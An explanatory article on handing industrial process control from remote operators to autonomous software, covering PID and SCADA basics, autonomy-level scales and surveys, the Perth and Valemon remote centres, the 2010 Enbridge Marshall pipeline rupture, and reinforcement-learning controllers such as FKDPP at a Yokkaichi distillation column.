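# Handing industrial control from remote engineers to autonomous machines

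## How industrial control works and what is delegated

Industrial control means measuring a physical process and adjusting equipment to keep the process in the desired state. A refinery controls temperatures and pressures, a waterworks controls levels and flows, and a mine controls conveyors, fans and pumps. The computers and networks that do this are called operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT in its 2023 security guide as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The definition covers systems that heat buildings and run transport, as well as those in factories.

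For most of the history of OT, the operator, who watches a process and adjusts it, has sat close to the equipment. Many mines, pipelines and power stations have since moved their operators to a remote operations centre, an off-site control room from which people run one or more sites. A newer change is to hand part of the operator's work to software that chooses its own actions.

### One tank

A tank supplies water to a plant. The plant draws water from the bottom at a rate that varies through the day, a variable-speed pump adds water at the top, and a sensor measures the level. The operator wants two metres of water in the tank, and this target is called the setpoint. A controller reads the level, compares it with the setpoint, changes the pump speed according to the difference, and reads the level again. This cycle of measuring, comparing and acting is called a feedback loop, and a large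 plant has thousands of them.

How far to change the pump speed is a matter for the PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative), the standard recipe in process plants:

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

Here e is the error (the setpoint minus the measured level) and u is the pump speed. Kp, Ki and Kd are numbers an engineer tunes for this tank.

The proportional term responds to the current error. If Kp is 100% of full speed per metre, a level 10 centimetres low gives 10% speed. If the plant draws enough water to need the pump at 40%, the proportional term alone provides that speed only while the level is 40 centimetres low, so the level settles there. The integral term corrects this by adding up the error over time. It keeps growing while any shortfall remains, until the pump runs at 40% with the level at two metres. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is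 changing, so a sudden heavy draw speeds up the pump before the level has fallen far. It also magnifies small fluctuations in the reading, so engineers often set it to zero.

PID controllers react to an error after it has appeared, according to Control Design's history of the field. The formula does not account for the cause, so a leak, a heavy draw and a worn pump all produce the same response if they produce the same error.

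The rule usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs, repeating this cycle many times a second. The PLC also handles the yes-or-no logic around the loop, such as preventing the pump from starting while the inlet valve is shut. A refinery has too many loops for standalone controllers, so it uses a distributed control system (DCS), in which controllers throughout the plant are connected by one network and share displays, alarms and records in a control room. According to Control Design, the move from instrument panels to digital systems in the 1980s let one operator look after up to three times as much.

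Equipment spread along a pipeline or across a water district needs supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). Each site has its own PLC, and a control centre collects readings and sends commands over radio, telephone or satellite links. For example, the local loop holds a liquid level at its setpoint, while an operator at the centre changes that setpoint from two metres to three or chooses which of two pumps should run. Supervisory control means choosing setpoints, modes and sequences for the local loops rather than moving each valve. Machines took over the local loops decades ago, and companies are now delegating mostly supervisory work.

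Separate equipment is responsible for preventing accidents. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state, in which people can leave it without causing harm. If the tank held solvent, a second level sensor near the rim would cut power to the pump and close the inlet valve, regardless of the speed the controller had set. In other processes, the safe state requires flow to continue, as when a tank feeds cooling water to a hot reactor. The *Trend Report* from ACHEMA, the process industry's trade fair, describes safety under the standard IEC 61511 as a separate layer even in an autonomous plant. Software may adjust the process within defined limits, and the safety system acts independently of it.

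### Fixed rules and chosen responses

A PID loop is automation because an engineer fixed its rule in advance, and the same history of readings always gives the same output. Much more elaborate systems can also fit that description. ABB, a Swiss-Swedish supplier of control systems, built a "one button start-up" for Aasta Hansteen, a gas field 300 kilometres off the Norwegian coast. The button sets off a long fixed sequence that saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to ten hours per start. In *Autonomous systems*, an article from inside ABB, Isaksson and Gamer attribute the result to automating what supplier and customer had learned over many years of running platforms.

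An autonomous control system chooses its own responses within limits that people set, including responses to situations that nobody programmed individually. Sources disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. Isaksson and Gamer give the traditional definition of autonomy, a system that changes its behaviour without manual intervention in response to "anticipated or unanticipated events", which also covers much ordinary automation. Control Design uses a stricter definition, under which the system must respond to situations that its designers neither programmed nor anticipated. The human-factors researcher David Kaber rejects the idea that autonomy is simply a higher level of automation. According to *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026), he bases autonomy on viability, independence and self-governance, and judges it by how much a system requires of its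 environment, its human collaborators and its task protocols. A controller that needs an expert on call all night would do badly on that test, even if its algorithm were sophisticated.

Advanced process control is hard to classify as either automation or autonomy. This software, in use for decades, adjusts several parts of a process together to keep it near its most profitable point. Pier Vittorio Rebba, who heads ABB's autonomous-operations business, argues in Smart Industry's *Autonomy is a journey, not a switch* that such software already makes autonomous decisions within tight boundaries, but it could equally be called automation with more calculation. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) and agents built on large language models are newer and clearer candidates for autonomy.

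### The suppliers' levels

Suppliers describe the shift from one kind of control to the other in six levels, numbered 0 to 5. ABB published an early version in 2018, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, and the German Industry 4.0 programme adopted it. Trade reports now most often quote the version from ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research and consulting firm. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, uses its own names for six levels in *A Digital Transformation Leaders' Guide to Industrial Autonomy*. The table below matches Yokogawa's names to ARC's levels by number, though they may differ in meaning, and its last column applies ARC's descriptions to the tank.

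| Level | ARC's name | Yokogawa's name | At the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Manual | A person reads a gauge and switches the pump |
| 1 | Operations assistance | Semi-automated | A screen shows the level; a person sets the pump |
| 2 | Regulatory automation | Automated | A PID loop holds the setpoint |
| 3 | Advanced regulatory | Semi-autonomous | Programmed logic also deals with a list of known faults |
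| 4 | Select autonomy | Autonomous orchestration | Software detects a failing pump, starts the standby and informs people, who repair the first |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Autonomous operations | Nobody needs to intervene |

These scales come from suppliers and consultants, and placing a plant on one is a matter of judgement. Someone compares a written description of each level with a site they know, and that person often has something to sell or a programme to defend. ARC itself points out that different units in one plant are likely to be at different levels, so a single number for the whole plant hides the variation. The scales also disagree with one another. Control Design prints a six-step list in which "remote operations" is the fourth step, although moving the operator to another location does not change who chooses the response.

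ARC's example for level 4, which it calls the first true autonomy, is also awkward because from outside it looks much like older automation. Engineers have long wired standby pumps to start by a fixed rule when pressure drops. *Achieving Autonomous Operations* (2025), in the German automation journal *atp*, tries to make the assessment more rigorous with matrices for a plant's assets, process and production. These make the assessment more orderly, but it still depends on judgement.

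### The forecast for 2030

The best-known forecast in the field depends on these levels. In June and July 2020, the research firm Omdia surveyed 504 decision-makers in process industries for Yokogawa. Yokogawa (2020) reported that 64% of them expected their primary operations to be fully autonomous by 2030, ranging from 56% in Western Europe to 71% in Asia-Pacific. The survey placed 1% of companies at level 5 of Yokogawa's scale in 2020 and forecast 19% for 2023. It took place in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when companies had an obvious reason to want plants that could run without people on site. Remote operation was much further along, and Yokogawa's *The Outlook for the Shift to Industrial Autonomy* (2020) reports that 79% of companies were already using or piloting it.

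Even a single supplier's publications used the terms inconsistently. Yokogawa's *The Acceleration of Industrial Autonomy*, a follow-up, states that 30% of companies "had implemented autonomous operations" in 2020. This figure is much higher than the 1% at level 5 because the 2020 announcement had counted semi-autonomous operations together with autonomous ones.

A newer survey seems in line with the forecast, but its figures are self-reported. Schneider Electric, another supplier, commissioned the poll of 400 energy and chemicals executives in 12 countries and released it in March 2026. Gas Processing News' *Schneider Electric global study shows energy industry ramping up investment* (2026) reports the headline claim that close to a third of operations are already fully autonomous, with almost half to follow by 2030. Electrical Times' *New Schneider Electric research finds UK industry lags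 in autonomous operations* (2026) reports that 8% of organisations in Britain "describe themselves" that way.

Schneider also claims that companies operate at "70% autonomy". According to Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate*, this figure comes from executives rating their companies at an average of 3.52 out of 5 on ARC's scale, or about 70%. By the same conversion, a plant with nothing but PID loops would be 40% autonomous. The executives aim for an average of 4.02 in 2030, which Control Global describes as systems that run defined scenarios while people oversee and correct them. That is roughly one level below what most of Yokogawa's respondents expected for the same year.

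Engineers at companies that buy automation rate themselves lower. In a poll at the November 2025 annual meeting of NAMUR, a Germany-based association of companies that use automation in the process industries, most participants put themselves at level 2 on a similar scale, according to ACHEMA. ACHEMA gives no percentages, and the participants, like Schneider's executives, were rating themselves. KROHNE's *NAMUR Annual General Meeting 2025* puts attendance at around 650 and calls the meeting one of the most important events for Germany's chemical industry, so the poll may be a poor guide to the Gulf or Asia, which lead in Schneider's figures.

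This evidence is thin, but other accounts agree with it, including some from people who have good reason to promote the market. Rebba writes that people still run most plants and that the plants he foresees in the near to medium term are "not unmanned". Yokogawa's *A Journey Toward Autonomous Operations* places most process companies at its "Automated" level or below and calls completely autonomous plants unlikely in the short to mid term. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, from 2026, finds that most chemical facilities are highly automated but still depend on human oversight. One software executive told the magazine that many of his customers work with paper, binders and walkie-talkies.

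In 2026, the typical plant is probably near level 2, with some units well above it. For 64% of companies to reach level 5 in about four years, they would have to rebuild faster than any of these accounts describes. The forecast could still appear to come true if enough companies describe themselves as level 5.

### Four arrangements and a failing pump

Plants are easier to tell apart by where the people are and whether a person or a machine chooses the response than by level. The four arrangements are people on site, people off site, a machine supervised by people off site, and a machine alone.

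Suppose the tank has a second pump on standby, and a bearing in the running pump begins to wear. As the pump weakens, the integral term raises its speed to make up the loss, so at first the level reading stays at two metres. The wear shows up in vibration, heat, motor current, and a pump speed that rises week by week.

At a staffed site, people notice that a pump is wearing out, decide what to do and do it. An operator on a round hears the bearing or feels heat in the casing and radios the control room, where another operator decides to switch to the standby pump. Someone opens the standby's valves, starts it and stops the worn pump, and a fitter may take the worn one apart the same afternoon.

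If the operators work from a remote operations centre 500 kilometres away, nobody hears a failing bearing. Detecting the fault then depends on someone having bought a vibration sensor and on an operator picking out its alarm from those of several other sites. The operator still decides what to do. The command travels over the SCADA link and the PLC carries it out, but a crew has to drive to the site to make the repair.

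In the third arrangement, software tracks vibration, current and speed together, detects the pattern of a failing pump and selects the response. If the software recommends switching to the standby pump and waits for approval, the supervising operator still decides, at least formally. If it starts the standby pump and then reports, as in ARC's level 4, the operator decides only whether to reverse the switch. ABB's *Autonomous systems* says of its own level 3 that the operator must be ready to take back control whenever the system prompts them. A takeover is when a person resumes control, either on request or on their own judgement.

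An autonomous machine does the same detecting, choosing and switching unsupervised, and a person reads about it in a log some days later. Someone still has to fix the broken pump, unless the plant is designed to run without hands-on work. Rebba recalls working in about 2012 on a plant with no permanent workforce, where helicopters would lift out whole modules and engineers designed hardware to be replaced instead of repaired. If the standby also fails, no operator is there to improvise, so the machine has to reach a safe state by itself or leave that to the safety instrumented system.

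The pump example raises three questions that matter for every process in which a machine takes over decisions. The first is how reliably the standby starts when it should, and how much running it would take to demonstrate that. The second is how the ways of failing change. A vibration sensor whose reading has drifted could lead the software to take a healthy pump out of service and start a bad one, and the same software at forty sites could repeat the mistake at all of them. The third is who is accountable if the tank overflows after a changeover that no person ordered. It could be the operator who was supervising, the supplier who wrote the software, or the operating company, which runs the site and holds its permit.

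## What engineers do in a remote operations centre

An operator in a remote operations centre sits at several screens, much like an operator in a control room on site. But the equipment may be more than a thousand kilometres away, and the person at the next desk may be running a different mine or pipeline. Two mining centres in Perth and a gas platform run from Bergen show how companies divide work between the centre and the site.

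### The Perth centres

Rio Tinto and BHP both run iron ore operations in the Pilbara, in the north of Western Australia, from Perth, about 1,500 km to the south. Rio Tinto formally opened its centre in 2010 with 200 controllers and schedulers and more than 230 planning and support staff, according to NZ Herald's *Pilbara mining all by remote*. "Controllers" is the company's term for operators. BHP's centre started work at the end of 2012. It runs four processing hubs, five mining hubs, port facilities and more than 1,000 km of railway, according to BHP's *Celebrating 10 years of remote operations* (2023).

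Rio Tinto's operators can see the stockpiles on live cameras, along with the quality of the ore, the loading progress of each train or ship and when the next one will arrive, according to PACE Today's *The mine of the future is here*. Machines send readings such as oil pressure, haul trucks send data on the condition of their bearings and brake pads, and GPS shows where people are on site. BHP's operators have similar tools, including systems for trains, trucks and fixed plant, cameras, and radio links to the sites, according to iTnews' *BHP Billiton opens Perth remote control centre*.

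Rio Tinto's staff in Perth remotely run crushers, processing plants, trains, ports and power stations. Much of this equipment works automatically, but operators can override it, through a screen for a plant or with control sticks when loading a train. One operator typically handles two sites. The most manual job is rock-breaking. Rio Tinto's *Gamers become miners* describes how an operator breaks rocks that are too big for the crusher with a mechanical arm, using a games console and eight large video screens.

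Local crews still do the repairs and the work in the pit, so remote operators spend much of their time talking to them. The same Rio Tinto article describes a pit controller who once drove machines in the Pilbara and is now in constant contact with the mine supervisor, the operators on site and the schedulers. Rio Tinto's March 2026 job advertisement *Fixed plant controller* lists duties that include watching real-time data for deviations, escalating problems and working with site teams on production and maintenance.

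Rio Tinto has built extensive redundancy into the link. PACE Today reports five physically separate fibre connections through three telecoms carriers, and a satellite link. According to Dyson's *Remote control*, the centre also shares a protected power grid with Perth Airport's air traffic control and has a 9,000-litre diesel tank for its generators. None of these accounts explains what a crusher would do if every link failed, which matters more for safety than the number of cables. The BHP and iTnews articles do not cover link failure at all. The PLCs on site might keep holding their last setpoints with nobody in Perth watching, or engineers might have programmed them to stop after a certain time.

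### A platform run from shore

Valemon, a gas and condensate platform about 160 km from Bergen, is designed to shut itself down if it loses contact with the control room on shore. *Remote operation of Valemon* (2016), by the platform's operator Statoil (now Equinor), describes this as part of a fail-safe design with two communication routes that are always on and physically separate from other networks. The platform loses production whenever both routes fail.

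The Valemon platform has a crew aboard for 14 days and then is empty for 28. A team of 17 does the planned maintenance, and a team of five can go out between visits if something needs attention. The operators on shore have the same displays as the platform's control room, and they also take turns working offshore, so they know the equipment they are running. Staff on the neighbouring Kvitebjørn platform approve work permits and manage emergencies. When a crew is aboard, operators also staff the control room on Valemon, according to *Statoil Valemon control room solution* (2015) by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator.

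A well-designed control room still needs upkeep. Havtil audited the Valemon platform in March 2026 and found five breaches of requirements (*Equinor Valemon control room technical safety process safety and automation*, 2026). They included inadequate monitoring of the control room's alarm systems and a failure to update its displays. Such breaches concern the equipment a remote operator depends on most, though they do not necessarily mean that anyone missed an alarm.

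A platform can keep most of its crew when its control room operators move ashore. About 70 people worked on Ivar Aasen, another Norwegian platform, when Aker BP won approval to control it from land, and only four of them were control room operators, according to AOG Digital's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land*. The others could still inspect equipment such as pumps in person.

### The operator's six jobs

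The work at these centres comes down to six jobs:

1. reading the process
2. choosing setpoints
3. coordinating sites
4. judging alarms
5. stopping the process
6. sending people to look

Engineers can't judge the state of the process as well from a distance, as in the example of the failing pump. Operators in a control room on site also rely mainly on screens, but their colleagues on rounds notice things that nobody thought to measure.

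Choosing setpoints should be about as easy from shore as from a platform. Valemon's operators use the same displays in both places, and a valve responds to the same command. Remote operators may lack familiarity with how that particular plant behaves, which is a good reason for them to take turns working offshore.

Working remotely helps engineers coordinate sites because the people who run every part of the system can sit in one room. When heavy rain hit the Pilbara, Rio Tinto's schedulers rerouted trains to the parts of the network that were still dry. Greg Lilleyman, who ran the company's Pilbara iron ore business, told Dyson that plant operators who would otherwise never have spoken to each other were learning from sitting side by side. Dyson also reports the company's own figure of a 70% improvement in schedule reliability since 2008, but other things changed at the mines over those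 years, so the centre may account for only part of the improvement. A claim that maintenance staff became "200% more proactive" cannot be checked.

Judging alarms, stopping the process and sending people to look matter most when something has gone wrong. In July 2010, a remote operations centre in Edmonton, Canada, failed at all three.

### The Marshall rupture

The pipeline company Enbridge ran its whole network from Edmonton. Its Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, across Michigan to Sarnia, Ontario. The operator in charge of Line 6B was also responsible for three other lines. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), describes the rupture of Line 6B in detail.

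At 5:55 pm Michigan time on Sunday 25 July, the operator began a planned ten-hour shutdown. He stopped the pumps station by station and raised the pressure setting at a valve downstream from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. At 5:58 pm, less than a minute after the pressure change, the pipe split near the town of Marshall, leaving a gap about two metres long. Cracks had been growing in the corroded steel under the pipe's loose coating. An inspection in 2005 had recorded the crack that failed, but Enbridge's calculations had not led it to dig up that section of pipe.

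Three alarms reached Edmonton within seconds. Two were for abnormal pressure, and the third showed that the Marshall pumping station had shut itself down. By 6:03 pm, the leak-detection software had also raised a severe alarm, which meant that a large volume of oil was unaccounted for. The software compares the flow measured in the pipe with the flow that a hydraulic model predicts.

The analyst responsible for the software told the operator that the cause was column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms where the pressure is too low to keep the oil liquid. A vapour pocket and a rupture look similar on a screen because either way the pipe holds less oil than it should. Shutdowns also disturb the pressure, so the explanation seemed reasonable. However, vapour pockets usually form on high ground, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat.

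The leak alarm then cleared by itself, as it always did after a shutdown, because the software had no flow left to compare. The operator and his mentor took this as reassurance. Both had about 30 years' experience, although the operator was requalifying after six months' leave. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night. Enbridge's procedures required operators to stop the line at once and alert field staff if there were three or more signs of a leak, and the NTSB identified three in those first minutes. The line was already stopping, but the operators did not call field staff.

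The next shift took over at about 8 pm. Enbridge required a spoken handover but no written record, and neither the new operator nor one of the new shift leads heard about the leak alarm.

### Two restarts

The new operator restarted the line at 4:04 am, as scheduled, and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. A second analyst, who had spent 20 years as an operator, also blamed column separation. He then realised that nobody had adjusted the software for a pumping station closed for an inspection, which gave him another reason to distrust the software.

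Enbridge required operators to stop the line if they could not clear a suspected column separation within ten minutes. It adopted this limit after a rupture in Minnesota in 1991, when staff in Edmonton made the same mistake and kept pumping for more than an hour. This time, a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the line, which he estimated would take about 20 minutes.

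The mistaken diagnosis made the spill much worse. The usual remedy for column separation is to pump in more oil until the pressure closes the gap, so the operator took every sign that the pipe was still short of oil as a reason to keep pumping. He told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that the line must have drained, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." At around 5 am, he was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. He shut the line down at 5:03 am.

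At 6:35 am, a shift lead called the supervisor on duty, who said they could treat the alarms as a leak or as column separation. The analyst called the leak alarm false, and the supervisor told them to try the restart again. The operator at Sarnia could hardly believe it, and later told investigators that he had warned the two shift leads and the analyst about a leak. The second restart lasted from 7:20 to 7:52 am, and the pressure beyond Marshall never rose above four pounds per square inch. As his shift ended, the operator in Edmonton said that it looked like a leak and that "something about this feels wrong."

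The operator on the third shift went back through the records, found that pressure at Marshall had fallen sharply the previous evening, and told a shift lead. At 10:16 am, the other shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the pipeline. The manager did not think so, because he said nobody had phoned and "if it's a rupture someone's going to notice that." He was content to let Edmonton start the line a third time.

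Residents had been calling the emergency services about a smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched the area with a detector that would probably have missed the oil unless the oil was very close, and a gas company technician had found no gas leak. Dispatchers told later callers that a crew had already looked. At 11:17 am, a worker from another gas utility, who was in the area because of the complaints, called the control centre in Edmonton to report oil in a creek. Operators there began closing valves within a minute.

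The leak had gone unrecognised for 17 hours and 19 minutes. The NTSB put the spill at 843,444 gallons, of which 81% went into the broken pipe during the two restarts. The other 160,000 gallons or so would have escaped even if nobody had restarted the line. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the NTSB's report.

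### How much distance was to blame

Working remotely did not make it harder for operators to stop the line. They had the authority to shut it down on safety grounds, and they acted almost immediately once they believed there was a leak.

Sending people to look was harder. At a staffed plant, an operator can ask a colleague to check, but in Edmonton the request went to a manager in another city, who wanted more evidence before he would send anyone. The site was not hard to reach. Enbridge had a maintenance shop in Marshall, and one of its employees confirmed the spill 24 minutes after the gas worker's call. An earlier search could have taken longer, since nobody would have known exactly where to go, but the break was only 0.6 miles from the pumping station whose alarms had gone off.

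People near a fault can also miss it. The firefighters and the gas technician were close enough to smell the oil, but they were looking for gas. An empty site can be slow to inspect because nobody is there to look. When smoke developed in a switchgear room on the unstaffed Sleipner B platform in October 2024, ships cooled the structure with seawater from a distance and the company planned to send a helicopter with a thermal camera, according to Equinor's *Smoke development on the Sleipner B platform* (2024). Nobody was in danger because the platform was empty, but that also meant nobody could open the door and see what was burning.

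The evidence on judging alarms is harder to interpret. In 2005, the NTSB studied 13 accidents on pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids and found that operators had been slow to recognise the leak in ten. This shows that Marshall was not an isolated case, but the study did not compare these operators with others working next to their equipment. The NTSB's explanation for Marshall also has little to do with distance. The agency blamed poor training, confused procedures and weak teamwork, in which everyone deferred to an analyst who was not in charge. Staff had also grown used to breaking the ten-minute rule, and they treated the lack of phone calls as evidence that the pipe was intact. All of this could happen in a control room beside the pipe, although someone there might have smelled the oil.

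### The human baseline

Enbridge's emergency plan assumed that the centre would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes. At Marshall, this took about 17 hours. A machine that needed half an hour would be slower than the plan assumed but much faster than the people on duty that night.

Those people were not unusually careless. Calls to the leak-detection analysts averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. Very few of these calls can have involved a rupture, since few of the staff had ever seen one. An analyst who blamed every alarm on vapour or a faulty instrument would have been right almost every time, but would have missed a real rupture. A program trained on Enbridge's past alarms could have learned to do the same, and its high accuracy on days without a rupture would have hidden the problem.

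Much simpler software that just enforced the ten-minute limit might have done better. It would have ended the first restart after about 15 minutes instead of an hour, and someone would have had to rule out a leak before the second. It would also have stopped the line for some harmless vapour pockets, and pressure to avoid such stoppages had helped weaken the rule. A company that installed an automatic stop would have to resist repeatedly raising its limits.

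Operators in Edmonton also did things that a fixed limit cannot: two suspected a leak from the overall pattern, and a third searched the history without being told to. They were right, but the organisation gave their suspicions too little weight. Replacing the whole shift with software would remove these suspicions as well as the bad decisions, so a fair comparison has to count both.

The Marshall accident alone cannot show how often human supervision fails. The NTSB investigates accidents, so its files rarely include leaks that operators caught within minutes. To measure how good its operators are, a company would have to count those successes too, and test staff with simulated ruptures hidden among ordinary false alarms. Enbridge ran leak exercises on a simulator every year, but one of its operators said the simulator did not include the leak-detection alarms.

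## Learned controllers in chemical and gas plants

A learned controller acts on a rule it acquired by training on data or in a simulator, rather than one an engineer wrote. It may start work with no experience of the real plant, so gaps in a simulator, such as the missing alarms that an Enbridge operator described, matter even more. One learned controller has adjusted two valves on a distillation column in Japan since 2022, and several others now run part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

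### Learning from a reward

Both plants use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *Control of A Polyol Process Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhu, Rendall and colleagues, describes how such a program, called an agent, gradually learns a control policy by exploring and interacting with a system. For a plant, that system is usually a simulation of the process.

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, and the part that boils most easily leaves as vapour at the top. More steam gives a purer product, up to a point, but costs more.

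Once a minute, the controller receives the state, which is a set of measurements such as temperatures, the liquid level and the feed rate. It responds with an action, such as opening the steam valve by another 1%. A formula written by engineers then scores the result, and this score is the reward. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards:

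G = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum matters because extra steam costs money immediately, while the purity takes time to respond. If γ is 0.99, a reward an hour ahead counts for 55% of its value and a reward a day ahead for less than a millionth. Damage that appears weeks later would therefore have almost no influence on what a controller learns with that setting, even if the reward included a penalty for it.

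### Steam against purity

A simple reward for the column could be:

r = −(steam) − w × (purity shortfall)

Steam is in tonnes per hour, and the shortfall is in tenths of a percentage point below a target of 99.7%. The engineers choose the weight w. Suppose customers reject anything below 99.5% and the column can run in three ways:

| Steam | Purity | Reward if w = 0.2 | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 3 |
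|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 t/h | 99.2% | **−9.0** | −13 | −23 |
| 10 t/h | 99.6% | −10.2 | **−11** | −13 |
| 12 t/h | 99.7% | −12.0 | −12 | **−12** |

Training favours the option with the highest reward in each column, shown in bold. With a weight of 0.2, the controller uses 8 tonnes of steam an hour and makes a product that customers reject. With a weight of 1, it uses 10 tonnes and makes an acceptable product. With a weight of 3, it uses 12 tonnes, a fifth more than at a weight of 1, to reach a purity that no one requested. The best option changes at weights of 0.5 and 2, and engineers cannot use the learning algorithm to determine whether the weight should be above or below those values.

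A company that cut its steam use from 10 tonnes to 8 could truthfully report a 20% saving, but readers would learn little from that number without the purity figures.

### From the simulator to the valves

An untrained policy acts more or less at random, which would be dangerous in a real column, so engineers first build a simulator from physical equations and plant data. The agent runs the simulated column, records what happens after each action, updates its policy and tries again.

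*Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) gives an idea of what a good simulator contains. It uses a model of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. The model covers eight sections of the plant and 36 malfunction scenarios, including heavy rain, failed pumps and changes in the feed. In the experiment on a change in ethylene pressure, the program changed the setpoint of a PID loop. A learned controller can work above the ordinary loops in this way, as a supervising operator does, or it can move the valves itself.

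Errors in the simulator can do disproportionate harm because the agent is trained to maximize reward in simulation. If the simulated column recovers from a low liquid level faster than the real one, the agent may learn to run with the level too low.

The next stage is shadow running. The new controller receives live readings and calculates its actions, while the old controller or an operator stays in charge. Engineers can compare the two sets of decisions without risk, but they cannot observe how the plant would have responded to the new controller's choices. Advisory running goes further because operators carry out the recommendations they agree with, though the effects of the rejected ones remain unknown.

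In closed-loop control, the controller's output goes straight to the equipment. Separate software can limit how far and how fast each valve moves, and the safety instrumented system stays in place. Engineers can also freeze the policy at this point, so the controller in service is the one they tested.

### What engineers can check

Plants already have a more capable alternative to PID. Model predictive control (MPC), a common form of advanced process control, uses a mathematical model to forecast the process and plan several moves ahead. At each step, it finds the moves that minimise a cost such as:

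Σ [ (predicted value − setpoint)² + λ · (change in valve position)² ]

The sum runs over the steps in the forecast, and λ sets how strongly to discourage valve movement. The software also keeps the plan within stated limits. It carries out only the first move, takes new readings and plans again. If the water tank described earlier had a heavy draw at six every evening, MPC could fill it beforehand, which a PID loop could not do.

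| Controller | What engineers must supply | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| PID | Tuned numbers, but no model of the process | Read the formula, test its response and calculate how close it is to instability |
| MPC | A model of how the process responds, limits and a cost to minimise | Inspect its plan and compare its forecasts with what happened |
| Learned policy | A simulator or plenty of suitable data, and a reward | Test it in many simulated conditions, then in shadow and advisory running |

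A reinforcement learning controller trained on a simulator depends on a model, although promoters often present the method as a way to do without one. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, an article on the Saudi plant, describes agents that find their strategies "without predefined models", but also describes the high-fidelity simulator, itself a model, on which Yokogawa trained them. The controller no longer needs the simulator while running, but its quality still depends on how accurate the simulator was.

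The amount of engineering work that learned controllers save is also uncertain. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) points out that model-based controllers need good models, which engineers must refit when performance declines. But it also acknowledges that people setting up reinforcement learning spend much of their time adjusting the algorithm's own settings by trial and error.

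Model predictive control (MPC) is easier to check than a learned policy. If its forecasts start to miss, an engineer has an early sign that the model no longer fits the plant. A learned policy may output only a valve position, which gives the engineer no forecast to compare with the next reading.

One remedy is to train a policy that people can read. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) expressed a learned policy as an equation and wrote it into a script and a standard block for an industrial controller. In a simulated reactor, this policy reduced the deviation from the intended temperature by 0.3% at one setpoint and by 30.1% to 37.7% at three others. An engineer can examine such an equation before installing it, although a readable policy can still perform badly. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) instead keeps model predictive control and adds a learned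 estimate of long-term value that accounts for uncertainty. It was also tested on a simulated reactor.

### How FKDPP learns from few trials

The Japanese and Saudi plants use an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed it in 2018, the year of the conference paper *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control*. FKDPP combines three ideas that each reduce the number of trials needed.

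Dynamic policy programming discourages abrupt changes of policy. In each round of training, the agent maximises the reward minus a penalty:

r − (1/η) · KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

KL measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and η sets the penalty's strength. If opening a valve happens to work well in a few trials, the agent becomes somewhat more likely to open it but does not abandon everything it learned before. Random errors in successive rounds then tend to cancel out.

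A kernel is a formula for how similar two states are. It lets the agent estimate the value of an action in a new state from its results in similar ones, so a trial at 80°C also helps it estimate values at 81°C. The kernel part came from robotics. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) cites a 2017 paper by Cui, Matsubara and Sugimoto that applied kernel dynamic policy programming to robots with high-dimensional states, meaning many measurements at once.

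The factorial part reduces the number of options the policy has to score. Ten valves with five possible moves each have 9,765,625 combinations. If the policy chooses each valve's move separately, it has only 50 options to score, but it may miss combinations in which the right move for one valve depends on another's move.

*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a close relative of FKDPP with a faster approximation of the kernel. On a commercial simulator, the algorithm learned a stable policy without the simulator's equations and performed comparably to an advanced model-based controller. This is a respectable result, but not evidence that learned control is better than MPC. Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) used the same simulated process and made the updates more cautious, so that poorly chosen settings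 would not make the policy worse.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The Japanese column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi that passed from the chemical company JSR to ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The operators wanted to keep the liquid level steady and save steam by using as much waste heat as possible for heating. This meant adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

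ENEOS chose this column because conventional control had not solved the problem. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the company, said his team did not want to replace PID or advanced process control where they already worked well. Weather was part of the difficulty. Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* reports that experienced operators at many plants have to suspend automatic control when rain suddenly changes the air temperature.

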